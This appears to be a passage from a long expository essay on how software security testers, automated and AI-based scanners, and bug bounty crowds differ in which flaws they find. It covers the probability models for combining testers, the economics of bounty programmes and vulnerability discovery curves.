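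A cleaner approach is to follow the same tester over time on the same target. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) did this with an AI agent, running it three times against each of several deliberately vulnerable applications. The number of valid findings grew roughly in proportion to the time spent. A report from halfway through a run would have listed about half as many flaws, even though the agent's knowledge, method and tools were the same. This may not hold for longer tests or for human testers.

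Some variation would remain by chance even if all these causes stayed fixed. A tester might open one page before another, or be tired when a revealing error message appears. Measuring the effect of chance directly would require the same tester to attack the same target again without remembering the first attempt, which no person can do. The closest evidence from human testers is perhaps the eight flaws that Finifter overlooked despite finding similar ones in the same program.

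Software can attack the same target repeatedly, starting afresh each time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by AI models on a decoy system with three known flaws. Some attackers went for the file server first, and others began with the website. The order may hardly matter on such a small target, but on a large one it can determine what a tester reaches before time runs out. The study used a single target and warns that the preference might reverse on another.

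Testers can miss a flaw by chance or because they don't know how to find it. These two causes can produce the same average result but call for different remedies. Suppose half of all tests find a certain flaw. If every tester has a 50% chance of finding it, a second, independent week with the same tester raises the chance to 75%. But if half of all testers always find the flaw and the other half never do, a second week with the same tester leaves the chance at 50%. Hiring a different tester at random for the second week raises it to 75% in both cases.

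### What training can reduce and what needs another tester

An owner can easily remove some of the variation by giving better instructions. The experiments on attention suggest that reviewers who don't normally think about security will find far more flaws if someone asks them to. Clear instructions about scope can also help. Finifter could have read the framework code if that had been part of the job, although it would have taken longer.

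Training should help where testers lack knowledge that others already have. In the 2021 experiment, developers did much better with the flaw associated with a famous attack, although both flaws came from the same failure to check input. Braz and colleagues infer that teachers should use concrete attacks more, because people seem to remember them better than general advice. They did not test such a course, so the size of its effect on detection is unknown.

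Checklists mainly reduce variation in what testers examine. The systematic tests on OpenMRS, which followed a published standard, reached every category of weakness in the study, and two firms using that standard would presumably cover similar ground. They would not necessarily find the same flaws within each category, and they would not look for a kind of flaw that the standard's writers had not thought of.

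Lapses are harder to prevent through training. Of the 20 flaws that Finifter missed and the tool found, wider instructions might have caught the eight in framework code, and training might have caught the four without a counterpart, but he already knew how to find the other eight. A second search by almost any competent person or suitable tool would help find such flaws, even if the second tester had the same background, as long as the search did not repeat the same oversights.

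When one tester doesn't know a type of flaw, adding a second helps much more if the second does know it. In the online shop, the web specialist and the network specialist each have only a 10% chance of noticing that two simultaneous refund requests both pay out. If the testers search independently, using both specialists raises the chance of finding that flaw to 19%, while pairing one of them with the former payments programmer raises it to 64%. A course on payment systems could narrow this gap, but someone would first have to notice that the shop's testers lacked this knowledge.

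If an owner hires several testers with the same training, each should be more likely to find the flaws it teaches, but they may also all neglect the same things, as the convergence among users of the AI assistant suggests. None of these experiments trained a group of testers and then measured how much their findings overlapped. Until someone does, similar reports from two testers with the same training are weak evidence that the target has no other flaws.

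## What a second or fifth tester adds

An owner hires several testers to find more flaws. An extra tester adds only the flaws that all the others miss, so the gain depends on how much the testers' misses overlap.

### The formula for several testers

A group misses a flaw only if every tester in it does. Suppose the testers search independently and have detection probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for a certain flaw. The chance that they all miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it, so:

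chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the online shop, the web specialist, the network specialist and the former payments programmer have chances of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 of noticing that customers can open each other's invoices. The probability that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the group has a 78% chance of finding it. Adding the group's chances for all four flaws gives an average of 3.4 flaws found, compared with 2.4 for the web specialist alone.

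Finding at least one flaw takes far fewer people than finding every flaw. In *Die Mathematik des Verbergens*, Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch imagine a program with 20 flaws and searchers who each look at one random piece of it, with a 1% chance of hitting any particular flaw. Seven searchers have at least a 75% chance of finding a flaw, but it takes 424 to have the same chance of finding all 20. Real testers are much better than these searchers, but the same pattern held on the university network, where every tester found a way in but missed most of the flaws in the pool.

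### Why the average detection probability misleads

Suppose half of a target's flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and every tester has a 0.6 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.05 chance of finding each hard one. The average detection probability is 0.325. An owner who puts this average into the formula will expect five testers to find 1 − 0.675⁵, or 86%, of the flaws, but on average they will find 61%.

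| Testers | Prediction from the average | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 54% | 84% | 10% | 47% |
| 5 | 86% | 99% | 23% | 61% |
| 10 | 98% | Over 99% | 40% | 70% |
| 25 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 72% | 86% |

The prediction is too high from the second tester onward. The first tester misses 95% of the hard flaws but only 40% of the easy ones, so about 70% of the missed flaws are hard. The second tester finds 21% of the missed flaws, not the predicted 32.5%. After five testers, almost all the remaining flaws are hard, and a sixth tester finds only about 6% of what remains. It takes 25 testers to find the 86% of flaws that the owner expected five to find.

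### Testers with the same blind spots

These testers all found the same flaws hard, but they searched independently, so one tester's miss did not make another's more likely for any given flaw. Shared training can remove that independence, and shared tools have a similar effect. Suppose half of all firms teach their staff to look for a certain flaw. Their testers have a 60% chance of finding it, and other firms' testers have no chance. A tester from a randomly chosen firm then has a 30% chance. Five testers from five randomly chosen firms have an 83% chance of finding the flaw between them, but five from a single randomly chosen firm have only a 49% chance, because half the time none of them knows to look for it.

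Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how such dependence affects combinations of methods. They describe each method by its *difficulty function*, which gives the chance that one application of the method misses each flaw. Write a for method A's chance of missing a given flaw and b for method B's. If the two searches are independent for each given flaw, both miss it with probability a × b. Averaging over all the flaws gives:

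share missed by A and A = (average of a)² + variance of a

share missed by A and B = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The variance measures how much A's chance of missing a flaw differs from flaw to flaw. It is never negative, so the share of flaws missed after using a method twice is at least as large as the simple product. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the product is 0.456 and the variance is 0.076, so two testers both miss about 53% of the flaws.

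The covariance is positive if A and B tend to have trouble with the same flaws, and negative if flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. With a negative covariance, the pair misses even fewer flaws than the simple product suggests. A and B together beat two applications of A whenever their share missed is smaller, which rearranges to:

(average of a) × (average of b − average of a) < variance of a − covariance of a and b

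The left side is what is lost by using a method that is weaker on average, and the right side is what is gained because the methods miss different flaws. The online shop is a small example. Each tester counts as a method, and a repeated pair means two people with the same probabilities.

| Pair of testers | Product of average miss chances | Variance or covariance | Share missed | Flaws found, out of four |
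|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two web specialists | 0.1600 | 0.0950 | 0.2550 | 2.98 |
| Web and network specialists | 0.2600 | 0.0700 | 0.3300 | 2.68 |
| Two payments programmers | 0.2025 | 0.0125 | 0.2150 | 3.14 |
| Web specialist and payments programmer | 0.1800 | −0.0025 | 0.1775 | 3.29 |

The web specialist and the payments programmer make the best pair. A web specialist paired with the network specialist finds less than two web specialists do, because the network specialist is no better at finding any of the four flaws and much worse at finding two. Two payments programmers also find more than two web specialists, although one web specialist finds more than one payments programmer does. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) likewise point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the two best intrusion detectors do not necessarily make the best pair.

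An owner rarely knows these probabilities. But Littlewood and colleagues proved that if using method A twice works as well as using method B twice, using each once works better than either, as long as their difficulty functions differ at all. Under similar conditions, an owner with several methods should spread the work across them as evenly as possible.

### The railway experiment

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code and half to test the running program. The students then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, the results covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were hard for one group and easy for the other. In the second program, 15% of checkers but 94% of testers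 missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but 28% of testers missed another.

| Pair | Faults missed in program 1 | Faults missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Nobody worked in pairs, so these figures are calculated from individual results. The mixed pair did best in both programs, although the checkers were better on average. In the second program the covariance was negative, and the mixed pair's miss rate was below the 21.7% that the simple product gives. In the first program mixing still helped, although the covariance was slightly positive.

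Littlewood and colleagues also calculated that mixing would do slightly worse on a program with a larger share of the faults that testers are good at finding. Two testers would miss 19.2% of its faults, and the mixed pair 19.4%. But this calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which makes repeating a method look better than it is. Applying the same shares to the 16 individual faults gives about 23% for two testers and 19% for the mixed pair. The experiment therefore favours mixing even here, though the network specialist shows that a weak enough partner can reverse the result.

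### Repeated and mixed automated searches

Automated searches allow a direct comparison between repeating one tester and using several different ones. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive AI models on 95 known flaws in eight open-source projects. The models received the files containing each flaw but no description of it. The strongest model found 65 flaws in four passes, while one pass from each of the four leading models found a combined 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while the strongest model's four passes cost $128.

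Repetition was still useful, since a single pass found on average only 68% of what the same model found in four. But repeated passes agreed more often than independent passes would, even after allowing for the model's strength and the flaw's difficulty. Forty passes across all ten models, with background notes on the code, still missed 11 flaws. The researchers worked for AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities and had originally found these flaws. All ten models used the same prompts and procedure, so combining more varied methods might help more.

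Repeating a test adds more for some flaws than for others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), by the security company Snyk, tested whether AI models could find flaws that the company's own scanner had already reported. A model that found one of these flaws usually found it in all five identical scans, so repeat scans added few flaws of this kind.

Repeating a test also cannot reveal flaws that the method never examines. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library. In each scan, fixed rules picked out suspicious code, and an AI model then judged whether it was a flaw. Repeating the scan recovered some flaws that the model had wrongly dismissed. But only five of the 21 flaws later disclosed in that version ever reached the model, so more scans could not have found the other 16.

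### Each tester as a new environment

The diversity model does not explain why testers' difficulty functions differ. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, offer one explanation, based on how software improves as people test and repair it. In their theory, each bug affects a share E of the possible tests. Its chance of surviving t random tests is about e^(−Et), so testers quickly find the bugs that affect many tests. In a large program, the remaining bugs are increasingly ones that these tests seldom trigger. The share of tests that fail therefore falls only in proportion to 1/t, so halving it requires doubling the total testing.

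Testers concentrate on the uses they expect and the areas they know, rather than choosing tests at random. If a tester sends 1,000 requests to one-tenth of a website, that tenth improves as much as if the tester had spread 10,000 requests over the whole site, but the other nine-tenths don't improve at all. New failures become rare for that tester, which gives almost no information about what another tester would find. A new tester with different habits in effect puts the software in a new environment, where other bugs appear.

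Brady and colleagues compare debugging with natural selection. A species loses the genetic defects that matter in its present environment, and a change in that environment exposes others. They report that when a debugging team reaches diminishing returns and passes the software to another tester, the new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly.

The theory's slow 1/t decline fits a large set of failure records from IBM software, but its claim about new testers rests mainly on the researchers' own experience. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) later applied that claim to outsiders hunting bugs for rewards. The claim also depends on how much the new tester's habits differ, because someone with the same training and tools may bring much the same environment.

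Brady and colleagues add that testers work more efficiently in parallel than one after another because each finds bugs more often, though some of those bugs will be duplicates. With independent testers and equal effort, the formula gives the same expected pool whether they work in parallel or in sequence. Working in sequence lets the second team skip flaws that the owner has already repaired. Working in parallel takes less calendar time and prevents one team's report from influencing the other team.

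### More hours, a similar team or a different method

More hours from the same team make most sense if the team ran out of time, for example if its report lists areas it did not reach or if it was still finding flaws steadily on the last day. The team already knows the target, whereas a new team would spend part of its budget learning it. But extra hours do little to uncover flaws the team does not know how to recognise.

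A second team with similar training can catch the first team's oversights but shares its blind spots. The owner should keep the teams apart while they work, since a team that reads the other's notes may repeat its mistakes.

A different method becomes more useful once the first team has covered the target well, because a larger share of the remaining flaws are ones that team's method cannot reveal. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish *forced diversity* (requiring different approaches) from *tailored diversity* (choosing approaches whose strengths cover each other's known weaknesses). Tailoring requires results for each type of flaw, since an overall success rate doesn't show where a method is weak. If the shop's previous reports contain many database flaws but nothing about payments, the owner has some reason to hire the payments programmer next.

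The owner should compare options of equal cost. A code review that costs as much as three more weeks of testing is the better choice only if it adds more than those weeks would. The owner can also weight each flaw by the harm it could cause before taking the averages, without changing the formulas. A method that finds many trivial flaws may then lose its advantage.

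## Bug bounties: crowd size, diversity and diminishing returns

In a bug bounty, the owner sets a reward for reported flaws and outsiders decide whether to search. A successful programme can draw hundreds of people with different backgrounds, far more than a commissioned test would use. But the owner usually sees only the reports, not how many people searched or for how long. A month without reports may mean that few flaws remain or that few people looked.

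### From offer to payment

The owner first publishes an offer listing the systems people may attack (the scope) and the rewards for different kinds of flaw. Many owners use a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts programmes for many organisations. Participants, usually called bug hunters, pick a programme and search at their own expense. A hunter who finds a flaw writes a report explaining it and how to reproduce it.

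Staff at the owner or the platform then triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real, within scope and serious enough. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of similar reports on HackerOne and found that hunters with better reputations tended to get more favourable outcomes. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that most reports to Google lead to no confirmed flaw, while some lead to several.

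The staff also check for duplicates, meaning reports of a flaw someone has already reported. If the report passes, engineers repair the flaw and the owner pays the hunter, usually more for a more harmful flaw. A hunter who reports a flaw second often gets nothing. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, a report qualifies only if it is the first to give engineers enough to act on.

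Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, surveyed 159 hunters, who rated duplicate reports among their main difficulties. Some of the 24 hunters they interviewed blamed duplicates on owners who fix flaws too slowly, since other people can keep finding a flaw until it is fixed. Two said they avoided the kinds of flaw popular with other hunters.

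Unlike a contest, a bounty that pays only the first finder gives hunters a reason to look where others haven't, which may make their searches more varied. Duplicate reports are a programme's most direct record of how much hunters' findings overlap, but data that list only rewarded flaws leave them out.

### Adding people and keeping the same people

Maillart and colleagues studied rewarded findings in 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016. They compared programmes of different sizes, tracked discoveries over time, and counted how many flaws each hunter found in each programme. They described each relationship as a power law, in which doubling one quantity always multiplies the other by the same factor.

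| Comparison | Exponent | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in programmes with more successful hunters | 1.10 | 2.1 times as many findings |
| Rate of discovery as a programme ages | −0.40 | 24% fewer findings per week |
| How often one hunter reaches a given number of findings in a programme | −1.85 | 72% less often |

In the first row, crowds seem to escape diminishing returns. A programme with 100 successful hunters had about 12.6 times as many findings as one with 10, so each hunter in the larger programme found slightly more on average. The other two rows show steep declines. A typical programme received most of its reports soon after launch, although Twitter's rate stayed almost constant and the rate for VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months later.

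These results are compatible. Each hunter can expect only a limited number of findings in one programme, and new ones soon become rare. But if each new hunter contributes a similar average number, the total still grows roughly in proportion to the number of hunters. A few hunters find many flaws, but they are too rare to make the average grow without limit. Maillart and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 40 findings per hunter in their text, but at about 400 in a chart's caption.

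Maillart and colleagues also used expected payoff to explain why hunters move on to other programmes. They multiplied the chance of reaching a given number of findings by the total reward for that many. Within one programme, the chance falls as the −1.85 power of the number of findings and the total reward grows as the 1.40 power. The expected payoff therefore falls as the −0.45 power, so at the tenth finding it is about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, it rises slowly, as the 0.19 power, so hunters do better by spreading their searches over several programmes.

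Later findings cost the owner more. Total payments grew roughly as the number of findings to the power of 1.27, so ten times as many findings cost about 19 times as much.

Maillart and colleagues take the limit on each hunter as support for Brady and colleagues' theory that each tester puts software in a new environment. The limit fits that theory, but hunters might also stop because a newer programme offers easier money. The data do not include hours spent searching, so they do not show whether a hunter ran out of ideas or left for other reasons.

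### Whether crowds find flaws or flaws attract crowds

The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, so it doesn't show what happens when more people join one of them. Suppose ten hunters have found all 20 flaws in a small website, and 100 hunters have found all 200 flaws in a large one. The number of flaws found is exactly proportional to the number of hunters, but an extra hunter would find nothing new on either site.

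Hunters go where they expect to find flaws. In Akgul and colleagues' survey, hunters ranked scope as the most important factor in choosing a programme. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred larger scopes because they expected more flaws there. Twelve preferred newer programmes, and many interviewees treated a programme's age as a sign of how thoroughly others had searched it. The number of flaws in a programme must therefore explain part of the relationship between crowd size and findings.

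The data count only hunters with at least one rewarded finding, which also pushes the exponent towards one. Suppose 20 of 100 searchers each find one flaw in one programme, and 40 of 1,000 searchers each find one in another. The data would show twice as many hunters and twice as many findings for the second programme, although it had ten times as many searchers. Wang and colleagues report that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's programme never find a confirmed flaw.

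The number of reports a programme receives depends on more than how many flaws its target has. Maillart and colleagues tested how new programmes from other organisations affected existing ones. A launch elsewhere doesn't change the number of flaws in an existing target, but it can draw hunters away. Across 1,212 monthly observations, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for each existing programme, after allowing for the programme's age, web traffic and average reward.

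The estimate stayed negative when they also allowed for lasting differences between programmes. It shrank with programme age, reaching zero at about 16 months, perhaps because the hunters most willing to move had already left. Months with many launches may have been unusual in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. It still suggests that a programme can receive fewer reports simply because hunters have gone elsewhere.

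Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* that Google paid 501 bounties for flaws in Chrome over three years, while Mozilla paid 190 for flaws in Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 and Mozilla about $570,000. Firefox had far more flaws of critical severity, so its smaller number of bounties doesn't by itself show that it was more secure.

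Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a large private dataset and instrumental variables, a statistical method that isolates a cause's effect by using outside influences on that cause. Their results support the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types, not only popular targets. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty services.

None of this reliably predicts how many findings another 100 hunters would add to a particular programme. Extra attention probably produces extra findings, but doubling the crowd is unlikely to double the findings on an unchanged target.

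### How findings are spread across hunters

Finifter and colleagues report that most people who earned a reward for a flaw in Chrome or Firefox earned only one. Flaws reported through bounties still made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* quotes them as saying that Chrome had similar participation from repeat and first-time finders.

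Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of White Hat Behaviors in a Web Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, examined 16,446 reports by 3,254 people, an average of about five each, on Wooyun, then the main Chinese platform for disclosing flaws in websites. According to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015), the researchers concluded that the community as a whole mattered more than a few experts, and advised managers not to focus only on top contributors.

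Hunters differ greatly in output. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found a large productivity gap on another platform, which they thought likely to reflect differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools. But occasional finders can still matter because there are so many of them. If 90 hunters find one flaw each and ten find ten each, the 90 contribute 47% of the total.

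A large community does not guarantee every organisation a steady supply of reports. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) found in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* that the communities on Wooyun and HackerOne were large and growing, but many organisations on HackerOne received fewer reports over time. Programmes that paid more tended to receive more reports.

Outside hunters also find different kinds of flaws than internal teams do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) compared three sets of flaws in Firefox and Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome): those that outside hunters reported, those that internal teams found and those that attackers exploited. All three sets differed significantly. A bounty can therefore find some flaws that an internal team overlooks and still miss the ones that attackers use.

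### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the change to study how reward size affects the discovery of flaws. Their data cover 957 distinct flaws that 487 hunters reported in 2023 and 2024.

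Hunters reported an average of 35.4 confirmed flaws a month before the increase and 48.3 in the six months from July, a rise of about 37%. The average payment per flaw rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 0.21, so a 10% rise in pay went with about a 2% rise in findings.

| Type of flaw | Extra flaws per month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
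|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Report of exceptional quality ("high merit") | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The effect was much larger for the most valuable flaws when value was measured by tier, which describes the system under attack. The effect on severe flaws was little larger than on flaws in general, where severity describes the attack itself. Tier 0 flaws rose from about 1% to 7% of the total, but they had been so rare that the estimate of 7.24 is very uncertain.

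A small group of very productive new hunters arrived, though the number of newcomers each month hardly changed. None of the most productive newcomers had come from Google's other programmes. Established hunters also reported more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find flaws incidentally and care little about the exact reward, while a minority hunt for a living and go where the pay is best.

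The evidence that higher rewards caused the overall increase is weak. When Wang and colleagues estimated the jump in July, allowing for trends before and after, they found ten extra flaws a month, with a confidence interval from eight fewer to 28 more. Google also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products in October. Removing Cloud flaws, which made up about 40% of findings before the split, eliminated the overall increase but not the rise in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws. However, a large grant drew leading hunters away from the non-Cloud programme in December, which may have hidden part of any effect.

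Another weakness of the elasticities is that average payments depend on which flaws people report as well as on the posted rewards. Average payments rose by 76% in two Google programmes that kept their posted rewards about the same. The number of flaws may also have changed as engineers added and replaced code.

The Tier 0 result is still the best evidence here that the size of the reward affects what a crowd finds. Hunters submitted several times as many Tier 0 reports after Google raised its rewards in July 2024, so the scarcity of reports before then did not mean that little was left to find.

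### What an unclaimed reward shows

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes using rewards to measure security. Schechter defined a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $10,000 would profit by doing so. Schechter argued that if nobody claims the reward, the cost to break must be at least $10,000.

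The company could also start with a small reward and raise it until someone claims it. A hunter who already knows of a flaw might want to wait for more money, but another hunter could report it first. Ozment (2004) points out in *Bug Auctions* that the hunter can safely wait if two people seldom find the same flaw.

Ozment notes that an unclaimed reward is only a rough measure of the cost to break, because hunters also face other costs and risks. One risk is that someone else reports the flaw first. Suppose a hunter expects to spend $6,000 worth of time finding a flaw and thinks there is a 50% chance of being beaten to it. A $10,000 reward is then worth only $5,000 on average, so the hunter doesn't search, and the reward goes unclaimed even though finding the flaw would cost only $6,000.

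Let R be the reward, q the chance that a valid finding earns it, and C the expected cost of finding a flaw. A hunter motivated by money searches only if q × R exceeds C. If nobody claims the reward, that suggests C is at least q × R, which may be far below R. An attacker doesn't have to stay within scope or persuade a reviewer, so q can be low for hunters without making the system any safer from attack.

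Even this weaker bound covers only people who know about the offer and have considered it. Their costs include whatever they could have earned elsewhere, so a reward can go unclaimed because another company has launched a generous programme, even if the target is no harder to break. Someone may also have found a flaw and sold it for more. Wang and colleagues say that brokers who buy working attacks tend to offer far more than bounty programmes, though for a much narrower range of flaws.

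Chromium Blog's *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012) describes a significant drop in outside reports. Google's Chromium team took this as a sign that flaws were becoming harder to find, and raised rewards in response. That explanation is plausible, but hunters could also have lost interest. Raising rewards is sensible in both cases, and it also provides a test. If more reports soon arrive without a major change in the code, the flaws were probably there all along.

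An owner can also look for signs of effort. If hunters keep sending valid minor findings and duplicates of known flaws, but nothing serious, at least some capable people are looking. If nothing arrives at all, the more likely explanation is often a narrow scope, low rewards or a reputation for slow replies. Hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey rated slow replies as their biggest problem. Ozment suggested charging lower reporting fees to testers who register in advance, so that the owner would have some idea how many were active.

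### AI-written reports

Since 2025, the number of incoming reports has become a less reliable sign of human effort, because AI tools make it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues describe an influx of reports in 2025 that greatly increased reviewers' workload, sometimes to a critical degree. Zheng and colleagues cite complaints by Daniel Stenberg, founder of the open-source program curl, about the hours wasted on false reports. Some maintainers responded by screening reports before full review and tightening their submission rules.

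The burden falls heavily on projects with few staff. Even before the 2025 influx, maintainers of open-source software described pressure to review reports as one of their greatest difficulties (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024, *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve…*). Time spent disproving a false report delays the repair of real flaws, which gives other hunters more time to send duplicates.

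Automatic screening worked poorly in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. They took 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of them invalid, and set aside a fifth for testing. GPT-5, a 2025 model, identified only about 28% of the invalid reports in the test set. It rejected 9% of the valid ones, and about a third of the reports it rejected were invalid. A smaller model they trained on past decisions caught 43% of the invalid reports and rejected about 4% of the valid ones. These reports were not specifically AI-written, and newer models may do better.

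AI tools also help hunters find real flaws, and the tools kept improving in 2026. Wang and colleagues limited their main analysis to 2024 partly for this reason. The number of confirmed flaws at Google kept rising in 2025, but the researchers could not separate the effect of Google's higher rewards from the effects of AI tools, new AI products within scope and changes at other companies.

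## How finds fall off with further effort

A target may yield twenty flaws in its first month of testing and five in its sixth. To estimate how many remain, an analyst can use a *vulnerability discovery model*, a formula for how the number of known flaws grows with time or effort. The analyst takes a list of dated findings, ideally with the hours worked, and adjusts the formula's constants until its curve is close to the data. Extending the curve gives a forecast of how many flaws people will find in the next year and, with some formulas, an estimate of how many exist in total.

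Engineers first built such models for ordinary software faults. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, lists three conditions for using them. Testing must resemble the way people will later use the software, the software must stay the same apart from repairs, and the measure of time must reflect effort. Searches for security flaws often break all three. Attackers send inputs that ordinary users never would, developers keep adding code, and public databases record dates but not hours worked. A new technique can also produce a burst of findings that the earlier trend would not have predicted.

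### Three shapes of decline

The simplest model with a finite total treats all flaws as equally hard to find. If a target starts with N flaws and testers find the remaining ones at a constant rate b, then after time t:

flaws found = N × (1 − e^(−bt))

The rate of discovery is N × b × e^(−bt), which halves every 0.69/b. It falls exponentially because each finding uses up part of a fixed stock.

Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed an S-shaped curve, the logistic model:

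flaws found = B / (B × c × e^(−ABt) + 1)

Here B is the total number of flaws that endless testing would find, A sets the pace, and c determines how many flaws are known at the start. The rate of discovery equals A × (flaws found) × (flaws remaining), so discovery starts slowly, peaks when half the flaws have been found, and then slows again. A slow start is plausible if testers need time to learn a new product, or if few people examine it until it becomes popular.

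Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, derived a much slower decline for large systems whose flaws differ widely in difficulty. It matches the 1/t decline in Brady and colleagues' theory, where a flaw that testing triggers at an average rate E survives to time t with probability e^(−Et). Such a flaw adds E × e^(−Et) to the overall rate of discovery. Suppose that as many flaws take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on up the scale. Adding up their contributions gives:

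rate of discovery ≈ k / t

flaws found ≈ constant + k × ln(t)

The constant k reflects how many flaws lie in each band of difficulty. Each doubling of the total testing time reveals the same number of new flaws, about 0.69k.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, summarises Anderson's conclusion that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, each of which takes a million hours to find on average. If the owner pays for 100,000 hours of testing, the testers will find about 950. An attacker who needs only one of the other 9,050 will find one in about 110 hours on average.

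### Two forecasts from the same six months

In the invented example below, a team tests one product for the same number of hours every month. One curve is exponential, with a total of 60 flaws and b = 0.2 per month. The other is a slow-decay curve, 34 × ln(1 + t/2.5), adjusted to start from zero.

| Months of testing | Flaws found, exponential curve | Flaws found, slow-decay curve |
|---|---|---|
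| 1 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| 6 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| 12 | 54.6 | 59.8 |
| 24 | 59.5 | 80.3 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 109.4 |

During the first six months the curves differ by less than one flaw, which is smaller than the scatter real findings would show. If the exponential curve is right, 18 flaws remain after month six, and by the end of the second year the team will find about one every ten months. If the slow-decay curve is right, the team will find another 39 flaws by then and will still be finding more than one a month.

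OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prioritize security, showed a similar pattern. Ozment collected 39 flaws that were present in version 2.2 and were found between December 1997 and May 2000. Two of the models he tried fitted these data acceptably. One implied that 10.6 flaws remained, and the other, an S-shaped model, implied 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) then extended the record to November 2005 in *Milk or Wine*, starting from version 2.3. Their counts include 60 flaws that were already in version 2.3 but became known only after mid-2000, when the earlier data ended. The two studies used slightly different versions and databases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ozment later added a note to the 2005 paper telling readers to use the newer analysis.

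Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen used 30 major releases of four web browsers to compare models of how flaws are found over time. They scored each model on how well it fitted past findings and predicted later ones. A straight line did best for the first six to twelve months after a release, and logistic models did better after that. A straight line shows no decline in the rate of finds, so findings from a browser's first year give almost no information about its total number of flaws.

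### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Rescorla asked whether finding and repairing flaws visibly reduces the number left. He used ICAT, a US government institute's public database of flaws, and examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 separately. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve showed a statistically significant decline for any of the four. He also grouped 1,391 flaws from many programs by the year developers introduced them, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

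Pooling all the flaws did produce a downward curve, with a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla thought this analysis was biased towards showing depletion. Many of the programs were too new for anyone to have found ten-year-old flaws in them, and people may also lose interest in old programs.

Rescorla drew a controversial conclusion about publishing flaws. An announcement alerts attackers, and many users are slow to install repairs. If p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw independently, publication reduces the expected harm only if:

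p × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

If there are so many flaws that searching barely reduces their number, p is close to zero and publication does more harm than good.

However, failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none. For Red Hat, the best-fitting exponential curve had a half-life of about 20 months, with a standard error almost as large. Data this noisy are compatible with fairly rapid depletion or with none.

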